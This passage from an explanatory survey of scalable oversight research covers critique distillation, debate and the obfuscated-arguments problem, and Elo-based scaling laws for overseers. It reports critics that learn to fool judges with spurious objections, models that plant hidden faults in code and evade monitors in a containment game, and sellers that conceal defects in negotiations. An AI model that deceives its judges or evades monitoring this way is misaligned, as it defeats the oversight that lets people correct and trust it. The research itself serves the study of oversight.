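The comparison was with the strong model's first answers, not with answers it had revised without a critique, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt. Jin and colleagues partly checked this by reusing a critique that had earlier turned a right answer into a wrong one. They counted a task as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. On instruction following, the strong model solved 77.8% of the tasks alone, 90.8% when revising with ordinary critiques, and 88.0% when revising with the harmful critique. On science questions, the corresponding figures were 83.8%, 90.4% and 83.3%. The content of the critique therefore seems to matter more on the science questions, where revising with the harmful critique gained nothing.

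### Training the strong model on critiques

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model so that it would no longer need the critiques. Their procedure, on-policy critique distillation, repeats four steps:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, and the weak model criticises each one.
2. The strong model revises every answer using its critique. The method keeps the critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a check for relevance and usefulness.
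3. A copy of the strong model, the teacher, sees the question, the critique and the original answer. Another copy, the student, sees only the question and the original answer. At every word, training moves the student's probabilities for the next word toward the teacher's.
4. The trained student becomes the new strong model and writes new answers, which the weak model criticises again.

Training in step 3 minimises the KL divergence between student and teacher, summed over the words of the answer. Suppose an answer uses the wrong conversion factor and the critique is to check the units. At that point in the answer, the student might give the wrong number a probability of 70%, while the teacher, given the critique, gives it only 30%. Training lowers the student's probability toward 30%, even though the weak model never supplied the right number.

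In instruction following, the 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% and was still at that level when training ended. The science results were less stable. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 129 questions with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic. Its accuracy on 121 other questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes through the data but had fallen to 39.3% after the tenth. The paper reports the gain at the peak as its headline result, but a developer without the correct answers could not have identified that peak.

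The method also needs correct answers during training, because step 2 discards every critique that doesn't lead to one. In effect, the answer key is the judge and the weak model supplies hints. The method's success shows that a weak model's hints can be part of successful training, but not that they can replace a reliable judge. Without the answer key, only the check for usefulness would remain, and misleading critiques would be more likely to get through.

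### From better verdicts to a better generator

Most of the evidence for assisted judges is about the quality of their verdicts. Saunders and colleagues, McAleese and colleagues, the two 2024 debate studies, and Elasky and colleagues all measured whether help made judges more accurate or more thorough. None trained a generator on the assisted verdicts and checked whether it improved.

Even if a critic makes judgments more accurate, training on those judgments doesn't necessarily produce a better model. McAleese and colleagues wanted to test this by training one model on judgments made with a critic and another on judgments made without one, but the experiment was too expensive. They warn that a critic can remove some human errors and introduce new, consistent ones, which the model being trained could learn to exploit.

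Jin and colleagues did measure a trained generator, although their setup included an answer key. Kenton and colleagues did so without one. When they added a critic to their training with a weaker judge, the generator's peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7% and no longer collapsed afterwards. They had to limit the critic's statements to 150 words because an unrestricted critic won almost every debate by writing at length. They also describe a concurrent study by Wells and others in which the generator's accuracy rose while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Training therefore affects the critic's behavior as well as the generator's, and measurements with untrained critics don't capture this.

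### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate also assumes that someone can find the flaw in a false argument. The main theoretical objection, the obfuscated-arguments problem, is that a debater can make an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

Suppose a debater defends a false conclusion with a 100-step argument, without knowing which one of the steps is wrong. The opponent can tell that the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step either. If the judge has time to examine only one step and the opponent picks it at random, the chance of exposing the flaw is 1%. The opponent could instead say there must be an error somewhere. But a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge can't accept this as a refutation.

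General caution doesn't solve the problem, because it lowers the judge's confidence in the true argument and the false one equally. If each argument has 100 independent steps and the judge considers each step 99% likely to be right, the judge should give either argument only a 37% chance of being sound.

This is an extreme case of a model that can detect a flaw but not explain it. Kenton and colleagues saw a milder version in an experiment. With access to correct labels, their critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it learned only slowly to convince the judge of the difference.

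Prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2025, changes the rules so that the second player gives a probability for each step instead of having to name the faulty one. The first player then has to show where those probabilities are wrong. This makes it hard for a first player who doesn't know where the flaw is to exploit the second player's ignorance of it. The proof that this works needs further assumptions, including that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities, and it is unclear how many real arguments satisfy them.

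Elasky and colleagues reply that the objection doesn't directly apply to their experiments, because the theory behind it assumes a different structure of argument and particular limits on computation. Their tasks also had an advantage that many others lack, because an input on which a program fails proves the program wrong even if nobody knows which line is at fault.

Few answers outside code and mathematics can be refuted so briefly. OpenAI notes that CriticGPT's training focused on errors a reviewer can point to in one place, while real mistakes may be spread across an answer. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan for solving climate change. A critic might object that the plan would harm the economy, but judging that objection requires an economic forecast, which may be no easier to evaluate than the plan.

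## Predicting oversight success from an Elo gap

The debate and critique experiments each covered a handful of model pairs, so a developer can't use them to predict how a judge would cope with a model that doesn't exist yet. Engels and colleagues (2025) proposed a formula for predicting this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer, in the judge's role, and an opponent that tries to evade detection. The formula gives the overseer's chance of winning. In a post about the work, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, they note that the United States sets numerical limits on accident rates for aircraft and nuclear reactors, while most arguments about weak overseers have been qualitative.

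### Elo ratings

The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a number. The difference between two ratings determines each player's chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A player rated 100 Elo points below an opponent wins 36% of the time. A player 400 points below wins 9% of the time, and one 1,000 points below wins 0.3%. The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry formula used in reward models on a different scale, with one point of a reward model's score equal to about 174 Elo points.

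A 400-point lead means winning with probability 10/11, or about 91%. The best of ten independent answers from a model has the same chance of beating an eleventh answer to the same request, because each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this as a yardstick, counting ten times as many independent attempts as a gain of exactly 400 points. The gain depends on someone being able to pick out the best attempt.

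### A floor, a rising line and a ceiling

Engels and colleagues measured a model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, the website where users compare two models' answers. The 14 models they list range from 1103 points, for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, to 1377, for a version of GPT-4o. The models played each oversight game against one another many times, as both overseer and opponent. The researchers used the results to calculate two ratings for each model in each game, one for each role. They call these ratings domain Elo and the Chatbot Arena rating general Elo.

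"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" predicts that domain Elo depends on general Elo in three stages. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, its domain Elo rises linearly with general Elo. Once it plays as well as the game allows, further general ability doesn't help.

A counting game showed all three stages. Two players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last token wins. The first player can always win by taking one token and then leaving a multiple of five after each of their own turns. The weakest models could not play properly, the middle ones improved steadily, and the strongest reached the ceiling. Even at the ceiling, the first player kept a higher rating than the second, because the rules favour whoever starts.

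Not every game shows a floor or a ceiling among the models tested. The researchers included one only when it improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameter.

### Why the slopes matter more than the gap

Suppose an overseer and an opponent with equal general Elo are evenly matched in a game, and the opponent then gains 400 general points. The overseer's new win rate depends on the opponent's slope, the number of domain points it gains per general point. With a slope of 1, the opponent gains 400 domain points and the overseer wins 9% of games. With a slope of 0.25, the opponent gains 100 domain points and the overseer wins 36%.

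The overseer's slope matters once developers improve both models. In the table's last column, each model has gained another 400 general points, so the gap between them is still 400.

| Overseer's slope | Opponent's slope | Overseer's chance at first | Chance after both improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 36% | 76% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 36% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 9% | 2% |

The general gap is 400 points throughout, yet the overseer's chance varies from 2% to 76%.

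The researchers fitted such lines to four oversight games:

- In Mafia, a party game, a group has to identify a hidden opponent among its members. Both sides improved with general ability, and the overseers improved faster.
- In debate, more capable judges chose the right side more often, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge.
- In a code review, the overseer had to notice a fault that another model had deliberately put into a program. Overseers had the higher ratings, but the opponents' line was steeper, so future opponents could overtake them.
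- In a simulated containment scenario, one model monitored another, and a third model decided which of them had succeeded. Overseers improved faster, though the opponents' results followed a line less closely.

In the code review, the opponents' line was steep because stronger models more often produced a fault that worked at all. They were no better at hiding faults, since the overseer was just as likely to notice a working fault from a strong model as from a weak one.

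Engels and colleagues advise developers to look for oversight tasks in which overseers start with an advantage and gain more from added ability than opponents do.

### Nested oversight

A developer may not have to cross the whole gap at once. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises one that is slightly stronger. Once approved, the stronger model supervises the next, and so on up to the target. Burns and colleagues used a similar chain in their bootstrapping experiments, but trained each model on the previous one's labels. Each step of nested oversight is a separate game, and the overseer has to win all of them. If the steps are independent, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

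Suppose both slopes are 1, the target is 500 general points above the first overseer, and the domain gap is 300, meaning that the target is 300 points better as an opponent than the first overseer is at overseeing. An opponent with the same general ability as the first overseer would be 500 points weaker than the target, and so 200 points behind the overseer. Overseers therefore have a 200-point advantage over opponents of equal general ability. If the developer divides the 500-point general gap into n equal steps, the opponent's lead at each step is 500/n − 200.

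| Steps | Opponent's lead at each step | Chance at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.43 | **0.18** |
| 3 | −33 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| 4 | −75 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 10 | −150 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

Going from one step to two nearly triples the chance of success at each step, which more than makes up for having to succeed twice. With three steps, each would need a 57% chance of success to match the overall chance with two, but the chance is only 55%. Further steps raise the chance at each step by less and less, because an overseer wins only 76% of games even against an opponent of equal general ability, while every added step is another opportunity to fail.

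More steps are worthwhile when the overseer has a larger advantage between equals. If the general gap is 1,000 points and the domain gap is still 300, that advantage is 700 points, and the chance of success rises from 15% with one step to 76% with six. A wider general gap makes oversight easier in this case because the target is no better at the game, while the models along the way are much weaker opponents. If opponents have the advantage between equals, the overseer will probably lose even the smallest step, so one direct attempt is the best option, even if its chances are poor.

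### Success rates at a gap of 400 points

The researchers used the fitted lines to calculate how often oversight would succeed against a target 400 general Elo points above the first overseer. Each figure assumes the best number of steps for that game.

| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Code review | 10.0% |
| Containment scenario | 9.4% |

The result for debate is worse than it looks, because the judge chooses between two sides and a coin flip would succeed half the time. In the other three games, where random play almost never wins, the predicted chance of success falls to almost zero at a gap of around 1,000 points. In debate it levels off near 50%, which is no better than guessing.

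The figures for the code review and the containment scenario are close to the 9% that the Elo formula gives for equal curves and a single step. Intermediate models therefore do little to improve the odds of successful oversight in these games, at least if the fitted lines are right.

### Whether one rating can stand for ability

The predictions depend on general Elo being a good measure of ability. Some evidence supports using Elo in this kind of work. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) trained agents to play video games and found that Elo followed predictable trends much more closely than average game score did.

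Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, discusses an audit of two million Chatbot Arena comparisons and concludes that companies have gamed Arena ratings, which may be a poor guide to capability. Engels and colleagues cite the same audit but still consider the ratings a reasonable, if imperfect, proxy.

Rating gaps also depend on who does the comparing. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that the Llama 3 models with 70 and 8 billion parameters are 52 points apart on a version of the Arena scale that corrects for writing style, but 100 points apart in a tournament judged by a language model. Claude 3 Opus is 34 points ahead of Yi Large on the Arena scale and 197 points behind it in the tournament.

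A single rating also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) points out that comparisons between language models often break this rule. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) reports that Elo can rank players inconsistently even when the rule holds.

Newer game experiments partly support the rising line. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten models play 22 social games. In the six games with hidden roles, which include a version of Mafia, the models' ratings correlated at about 0.8 with their scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. In economic games there was almost no correlation.

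Individual models departed from the trend, however. In one hidden-role game, GPT-5-mini was the best of the ten models on the side that had to find the hidden opponents, with 1296 points, but only average as a hidden opponent, with 1076. A line fitted to many models doesn't show which side a particular model will play better.

Skill in one contest doesn't reliably carry over to another either. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best at both chess and Werewolf (also called Mafia), but it lost chips overall at poker, where GPT-5.2 won the most.

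### A rival formula for spotting a liar

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, challenge both the straight line and the Elo formula. They reduced Mafia to an exchange between a liar, an informant who knows the truth, and a listener who has to decide which of them to believe. As the listener, the small model Grok 3 Mini identified the liar 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, which is generally more capable, did so 50.6% of the time, no better than chance and worse than two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

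Their formula for the liar's chance of winning is

log-odds = v × (m − d)

where m is the liar's skill at deceiving, d is the informant's skill at conveying the truth, and v is how strongly the listener responds to the difference. In an Elo formula, a better listener always lowers the liar's chance. Here it depends on who is more convincing. If m exceeds d by 0.5, doubling v from 1 to 2 raises the liar's chance from 62% to 73%. If d exceeds m by 0.5, the same change lowers it from 38% to 27%.

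On model combinations left out of the fit, the formula's squared error was 77% lower than the error from always predicting 50%. The formula has not replaced the Elo approach for other oversight games, but it suggests that improving the judge can make oversight less successful when the honest side argues badly. This matters for debate, where the judge relies on an honest debater to expose the flaw.

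### From single games to training

Every prediction for a 400-point gap lies outside the data, because the strongest and weakest of the listed models are only 274 points apart. The calculation also assumes that no model reaches a ceiling. True success rates would be lower than predicted if overseers reached theirs first, because opponents would keep improving against them, and higher if opponents reached theirs first. Engels and colleagues ran most of their experiments between February and April 2025, and developers have since released far more capable models. The 2026 game studies include some of these models but do not refit the oversight curves.

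The nested results also depend on the steps being independent, which nobody has tested. Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps and acknowledge that errors in a real chain could compound or partly offset one another. In the example with two steps, each succeeding 43% of the time, the chance that both succeed is 18% if the steps are independent. It would be 43% if they always succeeded or failed together, and zero if one succeeded only when the other failed.

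It is also unclear why the overseer winning a game should make the stronger model trustworthy. Catching the stronger model shows that it can't be trusted yet. Someone still has to correct it before it can supervise the next model, and the framework leaves out this step.

Detection may not even be enough to protect the weaker side. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi et al., 2026), which cites the framework but doesn't fit its curves, studied negotiations between models of unequal ability. A small monitoring model read the seller's reasoning and warned the buyer when the seller concealed a defect. Buyers then walked away more often, but weaker buyers still frequently accepted bad deals after a warning. A single rating for the overseer doesn't distinguish the ability to notice a problem from the ability to act on it.

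The opponents in these games followed instructions but did not learn from the outcomes, which is the largest difference from preference-based training. Their win rates therefore describe only the start of training, as does a checker's J measured once before training begins.

Engels and colleagues list RLHF among the more realistic games that most need testing. A test would have to track the judge's success rate throughout training for many generator-judge pairs. Wang's small experiments, which compare the capability gap with the judge's quality, come closest.
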